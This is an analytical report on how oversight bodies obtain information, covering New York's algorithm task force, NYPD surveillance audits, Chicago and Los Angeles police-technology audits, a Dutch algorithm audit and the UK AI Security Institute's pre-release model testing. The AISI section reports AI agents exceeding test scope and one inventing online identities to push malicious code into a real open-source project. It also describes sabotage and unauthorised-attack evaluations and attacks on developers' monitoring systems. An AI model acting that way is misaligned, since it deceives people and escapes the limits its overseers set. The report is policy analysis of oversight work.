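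This explains why access was missing without showing that it was unimportant. A legal right to records is meant to help when officials are unwilling to share them. But if each demand had needed the chair's signature or a majority vote, the city's nine representatives would have needed few allies to block one. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked for "Task Force members" to have the authority to demand records, which would avoid the problem if each member could use it alone.

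Even a strong right to records would not have been enough, because agencies do not always have the information. The AI Now Institute told the task force that some agencies, when they received public records requests, had claimed not to understand what their own technology could do. In such cases the vendor may be the only one who knows. Richardson's remedy, she told Nextgov, was for the city to contract only with firms willing to reveal how their technology worked and whom it might harm.

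Members saw the four examples, but their recommendations remained general. This is only weak evidence that more access would have achieved little, since the sample was tiny and the city's lawyers had to approve each example. The city also had no duty to follow any recommendation, however well informed, which is stronger evidence that the task force lacked more than access.

In the model that scores access, skill and authority, New York's task force scores about equally low on access and authority, and much higher on skill. Raising only one of the low scores would probably have done little to change how agencies behaved. But the task force could publish its findings without authority over agencies, so lack of access was the main limit on its ability to tell the public which systems the city used and whether they worked fairly. It did badly at informing the public. In testimony published as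 NYCLU (2020), the New York Civil Liberties Union said that the final report "offered New Yorkers little information on the actual use" of the systems.

### What the city discloses now

On the day the report came out, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer by executive order. Richardson dismissed it as an effort by the city "to seem like they did something". A steering committee was to support the officer, but its powers were unclear, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019). A week later Koo introduced a bill that would make agencies report every year on the automated decision systems they used.

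The city now has a reporting law of that kind, Local Law 35 of 2022. It requires each agency to report by the end of December on every "algorithmic tool" it used in the past year. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the reports must include each tool's name and purpose, the data it uses, any vendor involved and the date the agency began using it. The mayor's office must send a compilation of the reports to the mayor and the council speaker by the end of March.

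By October 2024, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation was coordinating reports from 45 agencies and had recently added 24 more offices, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). In the latest compilation, by the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (2026), a record number of agencies disclosed a record number of tools.

This is much more than the task force obtained, and it came from many of the same agencies. The law explains some of the difference but perhaps not all of it. The office described the 2024 round as the fifth, which suggests that annual collection began around 2020, before the council passed the law. If so, the mayor's administration voluntarily began work that its officials had called too much in 2019, which fits the view that the earlier obstacle was a lack of will. A law still has an advantage, since a later mayor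 cannot end the reporting simply by withdrawing an order.

New York still has no complete list of the automated systems its agencies use. Local Law 35 requires agencies to report only tools that use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis, and that make or help make decisions affecting the public. An agency could therefore leave out a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by a fixed formula, the kind of tool Whittaker and Cahn wanted to include. A city official, Alex Foard, told the council in 2024 that some uses of AI also fall outside the definition. Agencies may withhold details if disclosing them would break another law or endanger safety. The list also relies on agencies to report their own tools fully.

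Reporting also does not control how agencies use their tools. The New York State Comptroller, an outside auditor of city agencies, concluded in a February 2023 audit that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report certain uses of AI, but the city had no rules on how they could use it.

The council has since returned to the idea of a permanent overseer. In October 2024 it heard testimony on four bills, including one to create an oversight office and one to create a central list of approved AI tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Technology* (2024). Tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025) shows that an office of algorithmic accountability was on the technology committee's agenda again in November 2025, along with minimum standards for agencies and a public list of the systems the office had assessed. The coalition had requested something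 close to this kind of permanent office in its 2018 letter.

### Vermont, Seattle and Portland

Vermont created a statewide AI task force in 2018, five months after New York City created its own task force. Cahn presented Vermont's to the council as a better model. It heard experts at publicly broadcast hearings and posted its agendas and minutes, while New York's task force had a single web page. Vermont's task force needed no special powers to hear willing experts or publish its own minutes, so much of New York's secrecy was avoidable. But the comparison does not show that an advisory body can get internal records just by asking, since testimony from willing experts is a different kind of information.

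Seattle and Portland, Oregon, offer a more direct comparison of whether cities list the technologies they use. Seattle had passed a surveillance technology ordinance that the Brennan Center's Ángel Díaz described to the task force as stronger than the bill then before New York's council. By December 2019, Seattle was updating a list of its surveillance technologies every quarter, Nextgov reports. Portland had passed a privacy resolution calling for an evaluation of automated decision systems, but had not made an inventory of them. This difference is consistent with the argument that binding laws produce lists, but it involves only two cities, and Seattle's council may have been able to pass its ordinance because the city's agencies were already less resistant to disclosure.

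In June 2019 State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a task force on AI in New York's state government, and advocates from New York City advised him on how to avoid the city's mistakes. The city already had one alternative to another advisory group. The police department's inspector general had a legal right to records that the city's task force could only request.

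## Inspectors general and public auditors with a legal right to records

The Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD can demand information that New York's algorithm task force could only request. The office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, whose commissioner can compel witnesses to attend and question them under oath. The city charter also requires the office to report how often the police withheld information in the office's closed investigations. Yet in each of its first three audits under the city's surveillance law, the office concluded that it could not fully check whether the police were following their own rules.

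An audit can fail because the police refuse to hand over records, because nobody kept them, because a company holds them, or because the rules are too vague for anyone to break. A stronger right to demand records from the police solves only the first problem.

### What the POST Act requires

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act became law in July 2020. It covers equipment and software that the police use to collect or process video, location, biometric or similar information. Facial recognition and programs that search social media are both covered. For each technology, the police must publish an "impact and use policy" on ten topics. The topics include what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data, which outsiders can see the data and how the department checks that officers comply.

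The police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they start using a new technology, and the public has 45 days to comment. If they only enhance an existing technology or find a new use for it, they can publish an addendum without inviting comments. Every year the inspector general must assess whether the police obey the policies, describe any known or suspected violations, and recommend changes.

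Such an audit checks records against a rule, so the rule must be clear and the records reliable. For example, if a policy requires the police to delete video after 30 days, the auditor looks for older video.

### Thirty-six policies and no audit

The police published 36 draft policies on time in January 2021 and final versions that April. The New York City Department of Investigation, in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), found that the police had "largely complied" with the Act. But it found it could not do the audit the Act required, because the vast majority of the policies were too general.

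In 83% of the policies, the police used essentially the same language for the rules on using the technology. In 33 of the 36, they stated that there were no known health and safety issues, but they told the office that they had done no new research on this. Every policy allowed government agencies "at the local, state, and federal level" limited access to police computer systems without naming the agencies.

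The policy on licence plate readers set a five-year limit for keeping plate data. It also listed retention periods for "case investigation records", from one year to permanent, but did not explain when plate data became part of such a record. If an auditor found a photograph of a car that the police had kept for eight years, keeping it would break the five-year rule unless the photograph belonged to a case file with a longer limit. The auditor could therefore have full access to the police computers and still not know whether anyone had broken a rule.

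The police also wrote single policies for groups of technologies. They put Digidog, a four-legged robot with cameras and microphones, under the policy for "situational awareness cameras". They argued that the grouped technologies worked in similar ways, that grouping had helped them meet the deadline and that officers would have fewer policies to memorise. The office could not check whether the technologies worked in similar ways, because the internal list the police gave it did not describe what each one could do.

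One revision left the public with less information. The draft policies on facial recognition and social media tools had used the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", but the police deleted both terms after members of the public pointed out that neither had a standard definition. The Act did not require the police to say whether a tool used AI.

Police officials gave interviews and shared their list, and the office reviewed their training programmes. The main obstacle in 2022 was the Act, which specified the topics a policy had to cover but not how precise it had to be. The police could therefore comply with it and still leave the inspector general with too little in writing to audit against. Other cities required more detail. Seattle's report on its police licence plate readers ran to 353 pages and named the outside organisations that could see the data.

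### Records that the police did not have

The office also examined two technologies in depth, and there it found gaps that clearer policies would not have filled.

One was a program that searches social media for people who may match a suspect. The police kept no record of how investigators used it and did not know whether its owner kept one. They could not produce the company's terms of use because they had bought the program through another city department. If an officer had used it to look up a former partner, the inspector general would have had no police record of the search.

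The other was facial recognition. An investigator sends a photograph to a specialist unit, which may edit it to improve the search. The unit then uploads it to a portal provided by a federal programme against drug trafficking, where software compares it with arrest photographs from New York and New Jersey. Staff review the candidates and report possible matches to the investigator.

The police kept the request, the original photograph, the edited versions and the unit's report. They did not log each edit or note at what point in the editing they ran a search. The programme that ran the portal held the details of each search, including the software's estimate of how likely a match was.

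A badly edited photograph can lead the police to the wrong person. Professional guidelines call for a search after simple changes such as cropping, before anyone alters the face itself. The New York police reported having no rules on the type, order or number of edits, and some staff used Microsoft Paint. The department also used Adobe Photoshop, which can log edits automatically, but did not require staff to turn the log on.

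A subpoena cannot produce records that don't exist, so in several of its 15 recommendations the office asked the police to create them, for example by tracking each time they gave surveillance data to an outside agency. In two others, it asked for the terms on data access and retention in vendors' contracts.

### A security robot and a fleet of drones

The second audit covered five technologies that the police introduced in 2023: new Digidogs, the K5 security robot, StarChase, which fires GPS trackers onto fleeing cars, a fingerprint-scanning app, and an augmented-reality app that displays police data about a location. The New York City Department of Investigation found in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) that the police had not written a new policy for any of them. The police had added addenda to existing policies for four of the technologies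 and argued that an existing policy already covered the Digidogs. The inspector general's office accepted the use of addenda but found that they left out required information. It maintained that Digidog needed its own policy.

The office did obtain records that revealed details missing from the published policies. Purchase documents showed that each new Digidog had an arm, which the manufacturer said could open doors. The police had also bought a gas detector and a laser scanner that maps its surroundings in three dimensions. The published policy did not mention these features. An internal order allowed officers to use StarChase only for nine kinds of offence, while the published policy appeared to allow it for any crime if the circumstances were urgent enough.

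The K5 was harder to audit. This 398-pound robot patrolled the Times Square subway station between midnight and 6 a.m. in a trial from September 2023 to February 2024. The office asked for records of the trial's outcome but had received none when it published its report in May. The only record it had received about the trial was a deployment plan dated two weeks after the patrols began. The office could not determine whether the police had used the robot as their policies allowed.

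The office did not say why the records were missing. The police may have withheld an evaluation of the trial, or they may never have written one. The robot's video would have been another source, but the police kept it for only 30 days, so most of it was probably gone by the time the trial ended.

The third audit covered the New York City police's use of drones. The police had 14 drones in 2018 and 100 by November 2024. According to police policy, a single technical unit operated and supervised every flight. In *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), the New York City Department of Investigation found that at least five other parts of the police department, including the Transit Bureau and the Counterterrorism Division, had flown drones without that unit's involvement. But the police gave investigators deployment records from only the Transit Bureau, so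 they could not assess whether drone flights in general complied with the policy.

Here the missing records probably did exist. The police published data on their drone deployments, the city reported more than 4,000 flights in a year, and a computer system by then captured flight logs. It is still unclear whether the police refused to supply the other units' records or failed to gather them. Of the three audits, this one comes closest to showing that auditors can have a legal right to records and still not get them.

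The effect of a legal right to records also depends on how hard its holder presses for them. The office made 17 recommendations in its two 2024 reports, but none was for the police to hand over the missing records.

S.T.O.P. (2024), Cahn's privacy group, welcomed the drone report and said that "year after year, the NYPD continues to break the law". The audit supports that charge only for the published policy, which lacked information the Act requires, and could not establish whether officers had misused the drones.

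### The police response and a change in the law

The police rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations from 2022. They accepted five of the seven from May 2024 and rejected the other two because the Act did not explicitly require them. In March 2025 they accepted all ten recommendations on drones. For example, they agreed to state in the policy that officers outside the technical unit operate drones and supervise their use (NYPD, 2025).

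Agencies did not always do what they had agreed to do. The New York City Department of Investigation noted in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025) that the police had agreed to write a separate policy for Digidog but had not published one by the end of 2024.

In May 2025 the city council amended the POST Act through Local Law 56, which requires a policy for every new and distinct surveillance technology. The inspector general had suggested in 2022 that the council clarify this point. The police updated all their policies in February 2026, and the revision note in the NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) gives the amendment as the reason.

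The effect on the old recommendations was large. By April 2026 the police had fully implemented six of the 15 from 2022 and partly implemented three more, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). They had also implemented five of the seven from May 2024. One of those five was to describe how a technology might affect protected groups differently, which the police had earlier rejected as going beyond the law.

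This is fairly good evidence that the wording of the Act had been limiting the audits. The amendment changed the office's right to records very little, but the police changed their policies once the law was more specific. But New York also got a new police commissioner in November 2024 and a new mayor in January 2026.

The amendment has not solved the problem of missing records. Three of the 2022 recommendations remain rejected, apparently including the two on vendors' contracts. The police have also not fully implemented a May 2024 recommendation to track how officers use each technology. The inspector general may therefore have better rules to audit against but still lack the logs needed to check whether officers follow them.

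The new policies had not been fully audited by April 2026. The office published two investigative reports in 2025, but neither was a general audit under the POST Act. The office said the police had provided all the information it requested for its five open investigations, but that statement does not cover the K5 and drone audits, which the office had already closed.

In October 2023 the police adopted a procedure for telling parents when a child was added to the police database of alleged gang members. The office later found that the police had added children without notifying their parents. It had the same legal powers as in its other audits of the department, but this time it could check what the police had done against a clear, specific rule.

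### Chicago's count of gunshot alerts

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) avoided the problem of vague policies by asking what officers found when they responded to ShotSpotter alerts. ShotSpotter is a commercial system that uses microphones and software to detect and locate gunfire. The company's staff review the sounds before alerting the police.

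To answer this, the auditors needed records from the police and the city's emergency dispatchers, but not the company's software or a detailed policy on its use. They counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots. For 4,556 of these, or 9.1%, the recorded outcome was that officers had found evidence of a gun crime.

Only 41,830 of the alerts had a recorded outcome, and among those the share rises to 10.9%. The auditors also tried to count how often an alert led officers to stop someone. They could link 1,056 alerts, or 2.1%, to at least one stop through a shared event number. A keyword search of officers' written accounts found another 1,366 stops that might have followed an alert but had no matching number. The auditors warned that if poor record-keeping explained the low figures, it was preventing the city from learning whether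 the technology worked.

Alerts outside the 9.1% may still have been correct, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, without leaving a cartridge case that they can find. The company pointed out that the audit had not assessed the system's accuracy. Auditors would have needed an independent record of when and where people fired guns to do that, and police files cannot fully provide one. But the city was paying for a system that was supposed to help the police respond to gun crime, and the audit showed how seldom their responses produced evidence of a gun crime.

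The audit gave opponents of the system a number to cite, but changing the policy took three years and an election. The city had extended its $33 million contract to August 2023 before the audit came out, and it later extended it again. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on ending the contract, announced in February 2024 that he would let it lapse. The service stopped that September, although a majority of the city council wanted to keep it.

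### Los Angeles and the missing patrol times

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General had broad access to police department information but could not answer the main question about predictive policing. Its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined two programmes. PredPol was commercial software that forecast where property crimes were likely to happen. Operation LASER used data to identify areas with gun violence and gave people points for things such as gang membership, past arrests and contacts with the police. Officers then paid special attention to those they labelled "chronic offenders".

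An auditor who wants to know whether PredPol reduced crime needs the forecasts, a record of how much time officers spent in each forecast area, and crime figures for those areas and for similar ones that officers did not target. In Los Angeles, the police department's data on patrol time were too unreliable for the inspector general to draw firm conclusions about whether the programme worked. This problem did not depend on anyone refusing a request, because the police had already lost the chance to collect better data.

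The inspector general could say more about the list of chronic offenders, finding that police divisions had chosen and tracked people inconsistently and that some of those listed had little or no history of arrests for violent crime. To reach these findings, the inspector general only had to compare the programme's stated purpose with the files on the people it had selected.

The police had suspended the chronic offender programme in 2018, during the review, and they ended the rest of LASER in April 2019, a month after the report. They stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing financial pressure from the pandemic. Local activists had campaigned against both programmes for years, so the audit was only one of several causes. It may still have helped to end a programme without showing whether it worked, because the police could not show that it worked either.

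### The Dutch audit and the use of a prior standard

The Netherlands Court of Audit reached clearer verdicts in 2022, when it failed six of nine government algorithms. Dutch law entitles the court to the information it needs from central government, but New York's inspector general also had a strong legal position. An important difference was that the court had written its own standard, a framework for auditing algorithms published in 2021 that covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics.

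The framework expected organisations to check for bias and to know who had access to their data, so the gaps in records that the auditors found at the police and elsewhere counted as failures. The New York auditors found similar gaps in 2022, but the POST Act did not require the police to log their searches. Without a log, the auditors could not judge how officers had used the technology.

The Dutch approach tends to reward good paperwork. An organisation could document its tests and responsibilities perfectly and still run an algorithm that makes poor decisions, while a harmless algorithm could fail the audit for lack of documents. Chicago's method of counting outcomes can show that a system rarely helps without showing who is responsible or what they should fix.

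The Dutch government responded to the audit in part by promoting openness, and it launched its public Algorithm Register in December 2022. The register was very incomplete, and it gave the public much worse information than the auditors had obtained by asking about particular systems.

### Refused records and records that do not exist

The gaps in the American audits had different causes and therefore need different remedies.

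| What the auditors lacked | Why they lacked it | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rules for New York's surveillance tools | The POST Act did not require them | A more specific law, as in 2025 |
| A history of social media searches in New York | The police kept none, and the vendor may not have either | A contract that requires the vendor to keep logs and share them |
| A log of edits to photographs in New York | The police had no rule requiring one | A rule that staff turn on the log |
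| Results of the K5 trial | Unknown | A written answer on whether any records exist |
| Drone records from most police units | Unknown, but the records probably existed | Enforcement of the existing right |
| Reliable patrol times in Los Angeles | The police had collected poor data | Better data collection from the start of the programme |

Firmer use of legal powers would apparently have produced only the drone records, and possibly those on the K5. In the other cases, someone would have had to act earlier, when the council wrote the law, the city signed the contract or the police set up the programme.

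The model that scores access, skill and authority needs a refinement to allow for this. Access is itself limited by two things:

access = min(right to see records, quality of the records)

To illustrate with invented scores, New York's inspector general might score 8 for the right to see records and 3 for their quality, giving an access score of 3, the lower of the two. A stronger legal right would not improve access, but requiring the police to log their searches would help immediately. The task force might have scored 1 for its right to see records and 5 for their quality, so a legal right would have made a large difference, at least until the gaps that the inspector general found limited what it could learn.

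A city that buys software has the most influence over the vendor before it signs, because the contract is hard to change afterwards. If the contract does not require the vendor to keep a log and give auditors access to it, the city may have to pay for this later or do without. Chicago largely avoided this problem because its own dispatchers and officers had recorded what happened after each alert.

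Requiring agencies to explain why they could not supply a record would also help. New York's charter requires the inspector general to count the times the police did not give access, but the count does not separate refusals from records that never existed. Auditors could tell the two apart if the police had to sign a statement of whether they ever created the record, who holds it now and, if they deleted it, when. An auditor with the power to question officials under oath could then check whether the statement was true.

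## The UK AI Security Institute and access by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal right to see the models it wants to test. New York's inspector general, by contrast, has a legal right to police records but sometimes finds that nobody kept any. AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has always needed developers' consent to test unreleased models.

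### From the Bletchley pledges to joint tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments and companies backed government testing of new models before release. The companies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI as well as the original three. These pledges were not legally binding and did not specify how early developers had to give access or what kind of access they had to give, so a company could hand over a model the day before launch and still say it had kept its word.

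In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release. Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not given it early access. Both reports could be true, since AISI needed only one willing developer to begin. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. One difficulty is that developers often change a model until shortly before launch, so the final version may exist for only a few days before release.

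AISI published its first technical results in May 2024. They covered the models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and how well the models' safeguards worked. AISI did not name the models, so readers could not tell from the results which companies were cooperating.

Access improved that summer, when Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release. The British and American institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them. They published two joint evaluations before the end of the year. The first covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The testers had both models before launch and examined their abilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development. They published the Claude results four weeks after that model's release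 and the o1 results 13 days after o1's.

Despite those delays, a developer can act on private results before launch, and a published report could tell attackers which weaknesses to try. But outsiders could not check before launch whether the developer had acted on the results, because the report came out after the model was on sale.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "before release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, and published a short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking commitments on openness about safety it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had been among the model's outside testers. TIME reported that AISI had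 received the model only after the March release.

The two sides could agree on the dates and still disagree about whether Google had kept its promise. Google did not make the model generally available until June, so tests in April or May would have come before the full launch but after members of the public had started using the model. A promise of testing "before release" means little if the developer can decide which launch counts as the release. AISI lists no separate report on Gemini 2.5 Pro among its publications, so they do not settle the question.

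Other access deepened during 2025. By September, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic was giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. In November AISI published tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 two days after the model came out, and in December it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

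In April 2026, AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 to see whether they would sabotage AI safety research. By July, its staff were also attacking the systems that frontier developers use to monitor AI inside their own companies. No British law required developers to allow any of this, so the record up to that point supports the view that a skilled body can get a lot of access by cooperating.

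Access was uneven, however. Meta and xAI had also attended the Bletchley summit, but in July 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, credited only three other companies with giving access before release. A voluntary system works best with the developers most willing to be tested, and their models may not be the ones that most need testing.

### Mythos 5.1 is released without British testing

In late July 2026 a round of AISI's own tests went wrong. The testers had asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had left internet access on and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. AISI reported that agents took actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to persuade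 a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The volunteer rejected it, and AISI found no real-world harm.

On 1 September Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms with identical weights. Fable 5.1, which had stricter safeguards, went on general sale, while only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of both forms, called their cyber capabilities the strongest overall of any model the company had released. The card named the American non-profit METR as an outside tester, but its table of contents lists no section on AISI.

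The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. If the 2024 press reports were right, that can be true only of models released since then.

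AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 after the launch, as any customer could. But it had no access before launch, when Anthropic could still change the safeguards, and no access to the version with those safeguards relaxed. Fable's filters would have blocked much of the cyber work that AISI most wanted to examine.

OpenAI did give AISI its new model. The Cabinet Office told ITPro in September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would repeat the kind of behaviour seen in July. This time the testers simulated the whole environment in software, so nothing the model did could reach a real person. They turned off the model's cyber classifiers and found that it attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

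AISI could not run this test on Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Mythos 5 had caused most of the trouble in July. The public had Anthropic's own figures instead. Ticong reports that in the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. No public body had checked these figures before the model went to customers, though they may well be accurate.

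Comparing the two cases helps show whether information is what limits oversight. AISI had the same expertise and the same lack of legal powers in both, and the two releases came close together. It had access to GPT-6 Astra and produced a specific, unflattering finding about it, but it had no access to Mythos 5.1 and produced no pre-release finding. Lack of access was therefore what limited how much AISI could learn about Mythos 5.1. The comparison does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have delayed a launch because of a bad result.

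### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic has not given a full public explanation. There are at least three possible reasons.

The restriction to American users may partly explain why the next model was different, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organisations, as Ticong points out, and AISI had still tested it.

Another possible explanation is the July incident. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards and tightened its controls on others, so it had a safety reason to be wary of AISI's cyber tests. This might explain delaying those tests, but it is a weaker explanation for excluding AISI altogether. AISI also tests for biological risks and sabotage, and it showed in its tests of GPT-6 Astra that it could study cyber behaviour without an internet connection. OpenAI's model had also misbehaved in July, though much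 less, and OpenAI still gave AISI access to that model's successor.

The third is the White House's request that US agencies test new models first. Politico reported it on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Later accounts attribute Anthropic's decision to this request. For example, Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September prompted the company to restrict access to Mythos 5.1.

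The dates make this uncertain, because Anthropic released the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request. The White House may have asked privately before 1 September. A senior official told Politico that having the US review models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which suggests an older practice. But if the policy already covered every model, AISI should have received GPT-6 Astra only after US agencies had finished with it, and nobody has said publicly whether that happened. Anthropic may also have made its own decision in August and later found in the request a reason to continue.

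### The request and its reversal

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request became public two days later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month. Neither company confirmed this.

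The American official had cited security and the companies' nationality. President Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). That objection is about more than timing, and US testing would not resolve it.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic or Washington in public. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". In private, officials were more worried. The Financial Times reported that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that Washington would become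 the only reviewer of frontier AI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan, so developers could again give AISI unreleased models without displeasing the White House. Butcher's summary of that report includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models AISI could see again, although Politico's account of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

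Much of this story comes from unnamed officials, and some of it rests on a single newspaper.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it publicly |
| The White House asked for US testing first | An unnamed US official told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Press accounts, but neither Anthropic nor the White House on the record |
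| The White House reversed the request | The Telegraph; The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Trump's representatives and both companies had not immediately responded |
| Narayan's lobbying brought about the reversal | The Telegraph |

The accounts also differ on how strong the American action was. Butcher calls it an order and a ban, while Politico, Bloomberg's British source and Reuters describe a request. None of them identifies a law that the companies would have broken by refusing. The difference between an order and a request affects whether a British law could have helped.

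### Access to the November models

AISI and Anthropic were cooperating in public again by late October. On 23 October, each published its own analysis of the July incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines records from AISI's test runs to work out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic needed AISI's records to do this, so the government was giving information to the developer as well as receiving it.

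On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the new system card has a section on testing by AISI. Anthropic published the card with the model, so AISI very probably had access before release. The section appears among the alignment tests, which suggests that AISI examined the model's behaviour, but this does not establish whether AISI also repeated its cyber tests or how long it had to test the model.

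METR's schedule gives some idea of how much testing time AISI may have lost. METR (2026) recorded observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before release and one day before Politico reported the White House request. A private American group had therefore already examined the next model while the US government was asking developers to keep new models from AISI. If AISI had to wait until the reversal on 11 October, it had at most about four weeks before launch, still more than the roughly one week that outside evaluators had for some Claude models in 2025.

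It is less clear whether AISI tested OpenAI's next model before its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Two weeks later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported how well these models could break into a realistic company network without any deliberately planted weakness. AISI tested the models with cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so OpenAI must have given it special access. But the abstract gives no date for the tests, so they could have taken place before or after the launch.

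By December, AISI had regained privileged access to OpenAI's newest model and very probably early access to Anthropic's. It is not publicly known whether it had regained everything Anthropic gave it in 2025, which included several development versions and data from the classifiers.

### Did the agreements fail?

Critics of voluntary access can point out that AISI lost access to a model with record cyber capabilities weeks after the previous version had tried to plant malicious code in a real project. If agreements are meant to let testers see the most worrying models, this was a serious failure. AISI could not restore access by itself, so a minister had to lobby a foreign government, which might have refused.

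Defenders of access by agreement can reply that the system recovered quickly. Only 17 days passed between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, and 40 between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. Parliament could hardly have passed a law in that time, and enforcing an existing law in court might have taken longer. The reversal also suggests that someone in Washington or at the companies valued AISI's work, although the Telegraph credits diplomacy.

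During those forty days, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released at least two models after the one that AISI is known to have tested. When access was restored in October, AISI could examine later models, but it was too late to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

The agreements seem to have worked fairly well when the obstacle was the developers' own reluctance. Access widened after a poor start in 2024, and by 2026 it included unreleased models, weakened safeguards and internal monitoring systems. The agreements worked much less well when the obstacle was a government with power over the developers. An American company that annoys AISI risks some bad publicity, but one that annoys the White House risks export controls like those Washington imposed in June. AISI's skill gives developers a reason to cooperate, but more skill would not have removed the risk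 of export controls.

The episode weakens, but does not refute, Narayan's claim that Britain gets access through "capability, not statute". Capability explains why developers wanted AISI's help, but not why the access stopped in September or, on the Telegraph's account, why it returned.

### Whether to make testing a legal duty

British governments have considered a legal duty for some time. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would put the voluntary testing agreements into law in 2025, but no such law followed. In August 2026 Britain had still not announced mandatory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

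No British law could have made an American company defy an order from its own government. If US law forbade Anthropic to share a model with foreigners, the most Britain could do would be to keep the company's products out of the country, which would deprive British users of them and still leave AISI without the model.

Because the White House made a request rather than issuing an order, Anthropic and OpenAI apparently could have refused without breaking any American law, but they had no legal reason to refuse. If British law had required testing before a model went on sale in the UK, the companies could have told the White House that they had to either share the model or delay their British launch. That would have given them some protection and given Washington a commercial reason to relent. It might also have led the White House to replace its request with an order.

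The law would have to be drafted carefully to cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which was not for sale in the UK. A duty that applied to each product sold in the UK would have covered Fable 5.1, but that product's safeguards would have hidden much of what the testers wanted to know. To be useful, the duty would have to cover the underlying model and require the developer to supply a version with reduced safeguards.

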